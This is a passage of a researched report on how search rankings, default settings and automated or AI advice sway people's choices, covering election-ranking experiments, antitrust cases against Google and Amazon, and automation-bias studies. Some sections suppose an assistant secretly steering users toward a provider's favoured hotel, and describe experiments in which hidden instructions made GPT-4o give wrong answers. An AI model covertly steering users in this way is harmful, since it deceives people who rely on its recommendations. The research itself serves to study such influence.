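| San Diego, third result disguised | 68 | 36.7% | 16% | 100% |
| United States, online | 1,400 | 37.1% | 19% | 91.4% |
| India, during the election | 2,150 | 10.6% | 4% | 99.5% |

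In the large online experiment, whose participants had barely heard of either candidate, 70% chose Gillard after the search if the order favoured her, 54% if it was neutral and 33% if it favoured Abbott. Compared with the neutral order, a biased order alone therefore changed the choice of roughly one person in five.

### Noticing the bias, and being warned

The awareness figures probably overstate how well the bias was hidden. Epstein and Robertson asked whether anything about the rankings had "bothered" participants, and counted people as aware only if they said yes and then described the bias in their comments. They avoided asking about bias directly because a leading question would have produced false reports. But a participant who noticed the bias and didn't mind it, or didn't describe it, counted as unaware.

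In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) repeated the online experiment with the 2015 British election and tested warnings. Each version had 1,200 participants. Without a warning, votes for the favoured candidate rose by 39.0%, close to the earlier 37.1%. A banner naming the candidate the ranking favoured reduced the increase to 22.1%. When the researchers also marked every result with the candidate it supported, the increase fell to 13.8%, and people spent more time on lower-ranked results. Only an order that alternated between the two candidates prevented the effect completely.

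In the version without warnings, the 8.1% of participants who showed awareness of the bias moved further towards the favoured candidate than the rest, with an increase of 67.9% against 36.8%. The 2015 online experiment had found a smaller difference in the same direction. Epstein and Robertson suggest that people trust search rankings so much that they take a candidate's place at the top as confirmation that the candidate is better. But few participants noticed the bias, and those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways, since noticing it wasn't randomly assigned. With a warning banner, people who showed awareness moved less than those who didn't.

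These warnings worked in experiments where the researchers knew which way the ranking leaned and could say so. Williams-Ceci and colleagues tried a vaguer banner saying that the sources' reputations were unknown, and it lowered trust in accurate results but not in false ones. A general notice that an assistant's advice "may be biased" could fail in the same way, because users still wouldn't know which recommendation to doubt.

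### Later replications

Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, extended the design to three other subjects, using data collected in 2016. They selected people without strong views. The number holding the opinion favoured by the ranking rose by 25.0% on whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, 30.9% on fracking and 17.8% on whether people are born gay. In the AI experiment, the number rose from 124 to 155 of the 246 people who saw a biased order, an increase equal to 13% of that group. The bias was not disguised, and 38.2% of the group noticed it.

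Epstein took part in both of these replications, and a test by other researchers got a different result. *This Is Not What We Ordered* describes an experiment on five debated topics, with the analysis preregistered, or committed to in advance. Participants with mild opinions saw results that were balanced overall but ordered with different degrees of bias. A more biased order did not shift their attitudes more. The effect may therefore depend on how extreme the order is, how much people read, or whether they begin with any opinion at all.

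### How much would it matter in a real election?

In *Watching the watchers*, the computer scientist Katharina Zweig objects to the size of the published numbers. She calculates that in the Indian experiment, the most realistic of the five, the rankings moved between 2% and 4% of all participants, depending on the candidate. The original paper's summary gives shifts of "20% or more". Zweig traces this to a figure of 19.8% for the Indian experiment, which Epstein and Robertson reached by removing the 56 people who had moved away from the favoured candidate. They argued that a search company could identify such people and not show them the biased ranking.

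Epstein has also said that the shift can reach 80% in some groups. That number comes from moderate Republicans in the American online experiment, though Zweig attributes it to the Indian one. Zweig objects that researchers who divide participants by age, income, religion, marital status and party will find some group with a huge shift by chance, and this objection applies to either experiment.

Zweig doubts that the participants in India were undecided as a group, although Epstein and Robertson had recruited them as undecided. The participants rated their familiarity with the candidates between 7.7 and 8.5 out of 10. The Americans in the online experiment rated their familiarity with the Australian candidates at only 1.9, so the search supplied most of what they knew. Those who were more familiar with the candidates shifted about half as much.

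Epstein and Robertson estimate the largest winning margin that a biased ranking could overturn by multiplying the share of voters who are online, the share of those who are undecided, and the published increase. If 80% of voters are online, 10% of those are undecided and the increase is 37%, the margin is about 3% of the vote. Zweig points out that the paper wrongly describes the increase as the share of undecided voters who can be swayed. In a close two-way race, that share is about half the increase. The mistake doesn't affect the estimate of the margin, because each vote that switches sides changes the gap by two.

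It is harder to tell whether 37% is the right number to put into the formula. The experiments measured choices right after one search, with no exposure to campaigning, friends or television in between. The rankings were also extreme, with nearly everything on the first screen favouring one side. Zweig doubts that any ordinary query would return a single list mixing pages about both candidates in this way.

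The experiments show that a slanted order can move people with weak opinions. They don't show that Google's order is slanted or that the change lasts until election day, so they can't support Epstein's claim, in an article for ProMarket, that Google has probably been deciding more than 25% of the world's national elections. Even the 2% to 4% change in India could decide a very close election if it lasted.

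### When there is only one answer

An assistant's ordered list of five hotels is similar to the lists in these experiments, and the first hotel probably benefits from its position. If the assistant recommends only one hotel, an experimenter has no order to change and would have to vary which hotel it names. The experiment would then measure the effect of being recommended at all.

That effect could be larger than that of rank. Library users could find the most relevant article in fourth place because it was on the screen, and Expedia's customers read a hotel's page before booking. Someone who lets an assistant compare hotels and book one doesn't see the list or read the hotel's page. A prominent answer may also earn a kind of trust that first place in a list does not. *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which inaccurate featured snippets,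 the extracts that a search engine displays above its ordinary results, significantly affected what people found credible.

Part of the advantage of first place in a ranked list comes from people who stop reading once they find something acceptable. A single answer doesn't get this advantage because it has no competitors below it. A user who dislikes it may also ask for another, or look elsewhere, more readily than someone who has already picked from a list. The assistant may also give reasons for its answer, and a bad reason can put people off.

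Almost none of these experiments can test the effect of habit. Epstein's participants used an unfamiliar search engine once, for a few minutes, and Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested people on a single page about Covid-19. Their participants had years of experience with Google, but the researchers did not vary that experience, so they could not tell whether a long run of good answers makes people check less.

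## Field evidence from search engines, marketplaces and default settings

Companies also change rankings and defaults in real markets, where people spend their own money and have had years to form habits. Users' clicks therefore reflect habit as well as position and quality, and researchers can separate the three only when one changes and the others stay the same.

### Google's shopping results

In June 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion under EU competition rules for favouring its own price comparison service, now called Google Shopping. The EU's top court upheld the decision in September 2024. The Commission's press release on the fine, *Antitrust* (2017), describes how Google began in 2008 to place this service at or near the top of its search results. Google's ordinary ranking still applied to rival services and included criteria that pushed them down. Even the best-placed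 rival appeared, on average, on page four.

On desktop computers, the ten results on the first page received about 95% of clicks on ordinary results, and the top one alone received about 35%. The first result on page two received about 1%. Part of this difference arises because higher-ranked results tend to be better, but the European Commission also had evidence that moving the first result to third place cost it about half its clicks. *An engine not a camera* (2024) describes a later experiment that similarly swapped results on live Google pages.

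The Commission also relied on changes in traffic. Visits to Google's service grew 45-fold in the United Kingdom, 35-fold in Germany and 14-fold in Italy. This growth is weak evidence by itself, because online shopping was growing anyway and the service started from very little (Google wrote in a 2006 document that the service's predecessor "simply doesn't work"). The sudden traffic losses at some rival sites, which reached 85% in the United Kingdom and 92% in Germany, are stronger evidence, because a site's quality and its visitors' habits don't usually change that fast. Some of these sites later regained part of their traffic, but never all of it.

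These figures show that Google's ranking moved a very large number of visits, but not whether shoppers paid more or bought worse products. The Commission focused mainly on competition and argued that consumers lost a genuine choice of services.

### Does Amazon favour its own brands?

Amazon sells its own brands, such as Amazon Basics, next to other companies' products. If its batteries come first in a search, that may be favouritism, or they may be cheap and good. Reimers and Waldfogel (2024) call a ranking biased if a different order could have made buyers better off without making sellers worse off, or sellers better off without making buyers worse off. They compare two tests for this bias. The first checks whether Amazon's products rank higher than others with the same price, ratings and delivery time. It needs little data, but a good quality that the researcher didn't record can look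 like bias. The second compares the sales of products given the same prominence. If Amazon's products sell less well than the others, Amazon has probably placed them too high.

Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023), in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, recorded 3,019 searches by 184 American shoppers who had installed a browser extension. Within a search, Amazon's brands appeared about six places higher than other products. They were also cheaper and had more reviews. After accounting for such differences, the advantage was about four places, some 60% of the boost associated with a paid placement. The researchers could not see how often people clicked or bought each product, and they note that these rates might justify the higher ranking.

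A larger study, *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, covers more than 8 million search results on 22 Amazon sites. Using only rudimentary product information, it estimates that Amazon's own products have an average advantage of 24 places, which is large compared with that of other popular brands.

Jürgensmeier and Skiera (2023), in *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms*, found almost no favouritism in more than a million daily observations from Amazon's German, French and British sites. They measured how visible each product was across the whole site rather than in particular searches. In one of their two studies, they followed identical products whose default seller switched between Amazon and another company. Amazon's offers were significantly more visible in only one of eight samples, French bestsellers, by 4.9%. In the other study, Amazon Basics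 products were 46% to 50% less visible than close substitutes from other companies.

The studies cover different countries, and a product can do well in a few searches while being hard to find across the site. The choice of controls may also matter. Jürgensmeier and Skiera controlled for each product's sales rank, which helps measure its popularity but could hide some favouritism, because promoting a product also raises its sales.

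In Jürgensmeier and Skiera's survey, consumers overwhelmingly believed that Amazon favoured its own products, but most would not change how they shopped there even if someone proved it. A company in that position has little reason to fear general suspicion of bias.

### When Amazon's brands disappear

A biased ranking doesn't necessarily harm shoppers. In *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2025) ran an experiment with a browser extension that hid Amazon's brands from one group, hid a random set of products from another, and hid nothing from a third. Participants first shopped for assigned items, with a chance of winning a prize to encourage careful choices. The researchers then tracked their browsing for eight weeks.

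People who couldn't see Amazon's brands chose products with similar prices, ratings and delivery times, though with fewer reviews. They did not search more, look at more products or spend more time on other shopping sites. The researchers chose at random who would have Amazon's brands hidden, so differences in taste or habit between the groups cannot explain the results.

Using a model based on these choices, Farronato and colleagues estimate that removing Amazon's brands would cost shoppers 17 cents per search, or 5.4% of the benefit they get from shopping in these categories. Moving the brands down to the positions their price and ratings justify would also leave shoppers slightly worse off, because some of them like Amazon's brands and benefit from finding them quickly. The estimate covers only the short run, so it leaves out what happens if other companies stop developing new products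 because Amazon's always come first.

### Defaults and what people would have chosen

The best-known evidence on defaults comes from retirement saving. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea reported in 2001 that 49% of new employees at a large American company joined its savings plan when they had to sign up, compared with 86% after the company began enrolling people automatically. Employees could opt out at any time, so the new policy changed only what happened if they did nothing.

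In a 2003 experiment on organ donation, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people to imagine moving to a new state. When people had to opt in, 42% chose to be donors, compared with 82% when they had to opt out and 79% when they had to choose without a default. The group without a default lets researchers tell which default was closer to what people wanted, which they can't do if they only know how many people kept the default.

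A 2019 meta-analysis by Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies of defaults, with 73,675 participants. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, about equal to raising the share choosing an option from 50% to 75%. The results varied widely. Several studies found no significant effect, and in two, people chose an option less often when it was the default. Defaults worked better when people saw them as a recommendation or as something they already had. This is a reason to expect strong effects from defaults set by an assistant that also gives advice.

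### Paying people to try Bing

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, tested how much Google owes to defaults and how much to people preferring it. In spring 2024 they recruited American desktop users who agreed to install a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used. Their results cover the 1,461 people who kept it installed for two months. About 96% of them used Google at the start, and the rest used Microsoft's Bing. The researchers put the Google users into four groups at random:

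| Group | What the researchers did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Showed people how to change their bookmarks | Bing's share of searches stayed around 1% |
| Active choice | Asked which search engine people wanted as their default and helped them set it | 1.2% chose Bing |
| Switch bonus | Paid people to use Bing for 14 days, then asked them to choose again | For $10, 58% switched, and 33% of those kept Bing |
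| Default change | Paid people $10 to use Bing for two days, then left them alone | 81% accepted, and two months later Bing had 46% of the searches made by those who switched |

Only 1.2% of the active-choice group, who had to choose a search engine without trying Bing first, picked Bing. If only forgetfulness or the bother of changing a setting had kept people with Google, many more should have left. The switch-bonus group was offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks and then answered the same question. A third of those who had switched decided to keep Bing, which is about 19% of everyone offered the money. Many Google users therefore preferred Google partly because they had the wrong idea of Bing.

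When the researchers asked some of those who stayed with Bing why, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it (people could give both answers). Getting used to Bing may just mean forming a new habit, so the experiment does not completely separate habit from learning about quality.

Members of the default-change group had to use Bing for only two days to earn their payment, and nobody asked them to choose again afterward. Many were still using it two months later. Of those who took the exit survey, 38% said they wanted to keep Bing, while 42% said they had forgotten to change back or that it was too much effort. The second group had in effect used Bing for two months because they were paid $10 to switch.

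Allcott and colleagues describe these causes in a model that, in simplified form, comes down to one multiplication:

share who leave the default = share who ever pay attention × share of those who think the alternative is worth switching to

They estimate that 34% of people never pay attention to the choice, so at most 66% would leave a default even if the alternative were far better. The effort of switching turned out to be negligible. A choice screen can get people to pay attention, but it can't correct their beliefs about an alternative they haven't tried. The researchers used the full model to predict what several changes would do to the American desktop market:

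| Change | Market share | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays attention, switches without effort and knows how good both engines are | Bing rises from 11% to 24% | Gain of $6 per person a year |
| A choice screen when people install Chrome | Bing gains 1.3 percentage points | Small gain |
| Bing becomes the default in every browser | Bing gains 39 percentage points | Loss of $73 per person a year |
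| Bing is the default at first, and a choice screen follows later | Google loses 15 percentage points | Almost no change |

Google keeps about three quarters of the market even in the first row. Habit and wrong beliefs increase its share, but most people still prefer it.

The experiment has some limits. Participants were younger and better educated than American adults in general, and some groups were small. The default-change group had only 136 people. Three of the researchers also used to work at Microsoft Research, and another has consulted for Google in litigation.

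### When the results get worse

Half of the Google users offered $10 were also assigned to have the extension secretly reverse the order of Bing's ordinary results on every page if they switched. This is close to the laboratory experiments that reversed whole lists, except that people were doing their own searches for weeks.

In the normal order, the results people clicked had an average rank of 1.6. With the order reversed, people clicked results that Bing had originally ranked about fifth on average. That average would have stayed at 1.6 if they had chosen the same results regardless of position. But they also clicked the top result much less often than people who saw the normal order, so they weren't following position blindly.

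People who saw the reversed results rated Bing's quality lower than the other switchers did, but they didn't clearly use it less. Bing's share of their searches was 3.4 percentage points lower, which could be chance, although the data are also consistent with a drop of up to 9 points. Allcott and colleagues note that the American court in the Google case described similar evidence from Google's own experiments, in which a significant fall in quality would not have cost the company much revenue. Users may notice that answers have become worse and still not leave, which weakens the argument that a company would lose its users if it biased its answers.

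### The American case against Google

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta of the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2024) that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Google had paid companies such as Apple to make it the default search engine on phones and browsers. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google Loses US Antitrust Suit On Search Deals for Defaults* (2024), Mehta found that these payments, worth $26 billion, effectively blocked any competitor from succeeding.

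Critics thought the judge had given defaults too much weight. Reason's *Federal Court Rules That Google Illegally Maintained a Monopoly* quotes Geoffrey Manne, president of the International Center for Law and Economics, who pointed out that Google has an 80% share even on Windows computers, where Microsoft's browser Edge and Bing are the defaults. That shows many people will make an effort to get Google, but a Windows user who installs Chrome also gets Google as the new default. In Allcott and colleagues' sample, about 73% of Edge users searched with Bing, compared with about 1% of Chrome users. This comparison also mixes the effect of defaults with users' preferences, because people who want Google may be more likely to install Chrome.

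Google argues that Apple and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, chose it on merit, claiming that it "gave their users the best experience" (MediaPost, *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*). The experiment with Bing supports part of this, since nearly all Google users chose Google when asked. It also suggests that Google could benefit from paying to be the default even though most people would choose it anyway, because the payments keep people from trying other search engines.

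In September 2025, Mehta ruled on remedies in *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). He banned exclusive deals, including for the Gemini app, and ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors. But he let Google keep Chrome and continue paying for default placement. The final judgment followed in December 2025. 9to5Mac reports that Google can no longer share revenue on the condition that any of its services remain the default for more than a year, so competitors can make a better offer each year.

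Allcott and colleagues' results suggest that sharing data will not change much. They estimate that access to all of Google's data on searches and clicks would raise the share of Bing searches in which people click a result from 23.5% to 24.8%, although they call this estimate more speculative than the rest of their work. Users will notice no difference from annual contracts if Google wins every year, but the contracts could matter more if a competitor wins one, because its search engine would then reach people who had never tried it.

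Both sides have appealed, so the remedy could still become stricter or disappear. PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss* (2026) reports that Google asked the appeals court in May 2026 to overturn the ruling and that the remedies are meant to last six years. The Justice Department and a group of states want the court to reconsider whether to ban payments, arguing that Mehta never determined whether such a ban was needed, according to MLex's *US DOJ, states argue appeal of Google Search ruling* (2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026.

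### The assistant that comes with the phone

If assistants are like search engines, many people will keep whichever one their phone or browser opens by default, and most of them will say they prefer it. A setup screen that asks them to choose might do little, because they would be comparing an assistant they know with one they don't. Asking again after they have used a different one for two weeks would better test what they want.

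The default could matter more on a phone. Allcott and colleagues studied only desktop browsers and note that switching may be harder on mobile devices, and the European Commission found that position had an even stronger effect on small screens. The default would matter less if people regularly used several assistants side by side. The Google users in the experiment rarely did this with search engines, having made about 98% of their searches on Google. But people may be more inclined to ask a second assistant about a medical symptom than to repeat a search for the weather.

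Defaults decide whose answers people read, and research on Amazon suggests what might happen if those answers left something out. Shoppers who couldn't see Amazon's brands bought similar products without searching any harder. If an assistant never mentioned one company's kettles, most users would probably buy another kettle and not miss the first. But the research covered purchases like batteries and paper towels, so it doesn't show whether people would look harder for a mortgage or health insurance.

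## Experiments on following automated and AI advice

Records of clicks and purchases rarely show whether someone accepted a bad recommendation, because nobody knows for certain which product would have suited them best. Experimenters can avoid this problem by setting a task that has a correct answer, giving people wrong advice and counting how many follow it. Psychologists began doing this with aircraft automation in the 1990s, and researchers have since done it with radiologists, shoppers and ChatGPT users.

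### Errors in a simulated cockpit

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, the psychologists who popularised the term automation bias, distinguish two kinds of error it can cause. People make an error of omission when they miss a problem that the system didn't flag, and an error of commission when they follow a wrong instruction from it.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students in a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a marker. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong directions for another six.

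Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.2 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong directions (65%), and only one student followed none. Yet they underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing on average that it was right about 82% of the time when it was right 94% of the time.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) treated the results as a serious warning about modern cockpits. But students with the aid handled more events correctly overall, 88.7 out of 100 compared with 83.7 for students without it, because the aid helped them with the 88 events it announced correctly.

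In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in simulated flights. Holding some of them accountable for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who felt accountable, whichever group they were in, checked the automation more and made fewer errors, though they may have been more careful people to begin with.

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency, meaning too little monitoring of an automated system, appears mainly when other tasks compete for attention. They similarly explained automation bias as a failure to give enough attention to information that could show the system is wrong. Both affect experts as well as beginners, and neither practice nor instructions reliably prevent them. Someone who asks an AI assistant for a hotel may well have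 competing tasks too, such as cooking dinner.

### Wrong suggestions for radiologists

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, *Radiology*, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

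| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Any radiologist who adopted a wrong suggestion got that image wrong, so the inexperienced group followed at most 80% of the wrong suggestions, the moderately experienced group 75% and the very experienced group 55%. The real shares are probably somewhat lower, since all three groups also made mistakes when the suggestion was right. The experiment had no group that worked without advice, so it doesn't show how well these radiologists would have done alone.

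*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns against applying the percentages directly to hospitals, partly because the AI system was simulated. A real system that was wrong on 12 of 40 images would probably not stay in use for long.

Bad advice can also affect where people look. In a later eye-tracking study, described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, AI suggestions wrongly cleared images that contained cancer. The median share of cancers that radiologists found fell from 71% to 39%, and they looked at the cancers less often and for less time. Missing these cancers is an error of omission, much like the ones in the simulated cockpit.

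### Choosing a car with a language model

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, ran a test closer to everyday use of an assistant. They asked 90 Americans to choose between two SUVs for a delivery business, five times in a row. The better car was the one with more cargo space relative to its length. The researchers randomly gave each participant either an ordinary search engine or a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 that answered in sentences.

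| | Ordinary search | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Queries per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Correct on the first four choices | 92% | 95% |
| Correct on the fifth choice | 93% | 47% |

The fifth choice involved a Toyota 4Runner, and the model tended to give its cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. Of the 51 people using the model, 30 asked only one question about this choice. The model gave 23 of them a wrong answer, and all 23 chose the wrong car. The other seven got a correct answer and chose the right one. Nobody who saw the wrong figure asked about it again, although it was oddly small for a large SUV.

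Afterwards, people who had used the model and people who had used the search engine rated their results about equally reliable. The model's users enjoyed the task much more, rating it 4.4 out of 5 compared with 3.1.

These results strongly support the premise that users accept the first answer, at least when nothing depends on it. Participants earned $4 whether they chose well or badly, so checking would have taken time without earning them more. Someone about to spend $40,000 on the car would have more reason to look at the manufacturer's website. GPT-3.5 is also long outdated, and newer assistants should make fewer mistakes of this kind, but that gives users less reason to check for them.

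### Trained physicians and tempting puzzles

In a randomised trial in 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT.

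*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given error-free ChatGPT recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for physicians whose recommendations included planted errors. Neither figure measures how often physicians adopted an error, but together they allow a rough estimate. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, accuracy in those cases fell by about 29 percentage points, or 37 by the trial's adjusted estimate. Wrong advice would then have led these physicians to miss the right diagnosis in about a third of the flawed cases. Because the comparison group had good AI advice, the trial can't show whether the physicians with flawed advice would have done better without ChatGPT.

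In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could ask GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made GPT-4o give the correct answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

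People with access to the AI asked it about slightly more than half of the puzzles and followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. They solved 71.0% of the puzzles when the AI was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, compared with 45.8% for people without help. People with access were more confident in their answers, at 77% compared with 65% for people without help.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. But the 79.8% figure overstates the AI's effect, because many people would have fallen for the tempting answer anyway. Ibrahim and colleagues make the same point about reliance research in general, noting that rates of agreement with an AI include people who already thought the same.

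The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. If the whole fall came from the 53% of puzzles on which people asked for advice, wrong advice spoiled the answers to about 27 in every 100 of those puzzles. This assumes that people who asked would have done as well alone as people who didn't.

### Evidence that people resist advice

Other experiments have found people too reluctant to take advice. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let people bet on the forecasts of either a statistical model or a human. Those who had watched the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it do better than the human. But Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people often gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm.

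It also seems to depend on seeing the mistake. Nobody told the people choosing SUVs that the model's figure was wrong, and people seldom find out that an assistant has steered them.

Studies of advice between people often measure how far someone moves towards it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If someone guesses that two cities are 400 km apart, hears 600 km from an adviser and settles on 460 km, they have moved 60 km of the 200 km towards the advice, which gives it a weight of 30%. When both people are equally well informed, averaging the two estimates is usually best, but participants in advice studies typically give the advice less than 50% weight. These participants make their own estimate before they hear the advice, whereas a person who asks an assistant which travel insurance to buy seldom has an opinion to defend.

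Laboratory tasks may also create some of the complacency that researchers measure. Skitka's students went through 100 similar events, and Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions to establish trust. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found in 1993 that people missed more failures of an automated system when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. Someone who asks an assistant about a rash, then a recipe and then a phone doesn't face such a repetitive series of tasks.

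Some evidence suggests that people are more careful in ordinary work. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted wrong computer diagnoses of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases. That is far below the highest rates in the laboratory, although it led to unnecessary drug treatment in 10%.

But people can follow a bad answer without first seeing a long run of good ones. The people choosing SUVs had made only four earlier choices, and Shaw and Nave's AI was wrong about half the time from the beginning. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show what happens after weeks of use.

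### When following the system makes sense

A person can overrely on particular answers while following a sensible general rule. Suppose that following a system's advice raises accuracy by g percentage points when the system is right and lowers it by l points when the system is wrong. On average, the user comes out ahead as long as the share of wrong answers is below

g ÷ (g + l)

The published results allow a rough calculation for the three experiments that included people without AI or automated help:

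| Experiment | Gain when the system was right | Loss when it was wrong | Error rate at which they cancel out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight simulator (Skitka) | 13 points | 52 points | 20% |
| Choosing an SUV (Spatharioti and colleagues) | 3 points | 46 points | 6% |
| Puzzles (Shaw and Nave) | 25 points | 14 points | 64% |

The calculation treats every mistake as equally serious and assumes that people would follow the system just as readily if it were wrong more often. The three-point gain for SUVs could be chance, and the figure leaves out the time people saved. Without help, people did so badly on the puzzles that even an AI that was wrong half the time improved their average.

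In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that measures such as trust and reliance often fail to capture when a decision aid is useful to clinicians. With AI assistants too, a high rate of following advice may just mean that the advice is good. Comparing how often people follow right and wrong advice is more informative. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time, so they could tell the two apart only slightly.

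If an assistant steered users in 5% of its recommendations and was otherwise as good as the SUV tool at its best, its error rate would be lower than all three in the table. Its users would be right to keep following it, but they would still overrely on it each time it steered them.

### Which remedies worked

In a second experiment with 120 people, Spatharioti and colleagues marked measurements in red when the model had assigned them a probability of 50% or less. On the choice where the model tended to be wrong, 26% of people chose correctly without marking and 53% with the red marking. When they also marked high-confidence measurements in green, 58% chose correctly.

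People who saw highlighting did better because they asked again. Among those who had put the whole comparison into their first question, 15 of the 31 with highlighting asked a useful follow-up, compared with 2 of the 19 without it. Asking again took extra time, and some people double-checked answers that were correct. They rated the tool slightly lower than people without highlighting did, though the difference could be due to chance.

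The highlighting worked under favourable conditions. The researchers chose a case in which the model was likely to be wrong and unsure, and they gave it the correct measurements from the second question onwards. A real assistant may be confidently wrong, or repeat its mistake when asked again. The colours also would not expose steering, because a model instructed by its provider to recommend a certain hotel may assign that hotel's name a very high probability.

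Kim and colleagues found in 2024 that people were less likely to accept an AI's wrong medical answers when it expressed doubt with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", though some still accepted them. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) note in *The Decision to Verify* that people with the AI in that study were less accurate overall than people without it.

Another remedy is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that asked people to decide first, made them wait for the AI's suggestion or showed it only on request. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company competing for users has little reason to adopt them. Deciding first is also of little use to someone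 who asks the assistant about travel insurance because they know nothing about it.

General warnings have often failed to prevent overreliance. Skitka's students knew that the aid could be wrong, and *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research in which clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after hearing that the system was unreliable. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training specifically about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not of omission, and that two people working together made both kinds of error as often as one person alone.

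Money and feedback helped more. In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, with 450 people, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and got immediate feedback on whether they were right. This group rejected 42.3% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without payment or feedback. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they had become more selective rather than generally more suspicious. Even so, they solved only 45.5% of the puzzles on which the AI was set to be wrong, compared with 64.2% on a puzzle they had to solve without it. The experiment can't separate the effect of payment from that of feedback, and shoppers rarely get feedback like this.

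Letting people check a chatbot's answers does not ensure that they will. Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. Participants were free to use any other source, and the researchers recorded which pages they opened. Some people always checked and others never did, and this depended more on how much they already trusted chatbots than on the particular answer. Those who always checked sometimes wasted effort because they wrongly assumed the questions were too hard for the chatbot.

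People also agreed more with the chatbot's wrong answers when it had a warm conversational style than when it was neutral, which gives a provider a way to increase reliance without changing any facts. Consulting another AI system predicted higher accuracy, but searching the web did not. Participants chose how to check the answers, so this may partly reflect who chose each method.

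## Does checking decline with repeated use?

Experiments lasting an hour or less show that many people accept an assistant's answers without checking them. They don't show that this trust is habitual, because a habit forms over time. Someone who never checked an answer, even in the first week, did not stop checking because of a long run of good answers.

### What would count as evidence

The best evidence would come from a study that followed the same people for months and recorded how often they checked the assistant's answers, while its accuracy stayed the same. If the assistant improves during the study, checking less is a sensible response. Comparing new users with experienced ones is weaker evidence, because the experienced group may check less simply because sceptical people stopped using the assistant. Surveys of trust don't measure checking, since someone can trust an assistant more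 while checking just as often.

Even a decline that met all these conditions could be reasonable. In the checking model described earlier, a user stops after 38 good answers because another check is no longer worth the effort. Researchers could distinguish this learning from habit by later showing users a few obvious mistakes. Users who had learned that the assistant was reliable should start checking again, while those acting out of habit would continue as before.

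### Four weeks with a fact-checking chatbot

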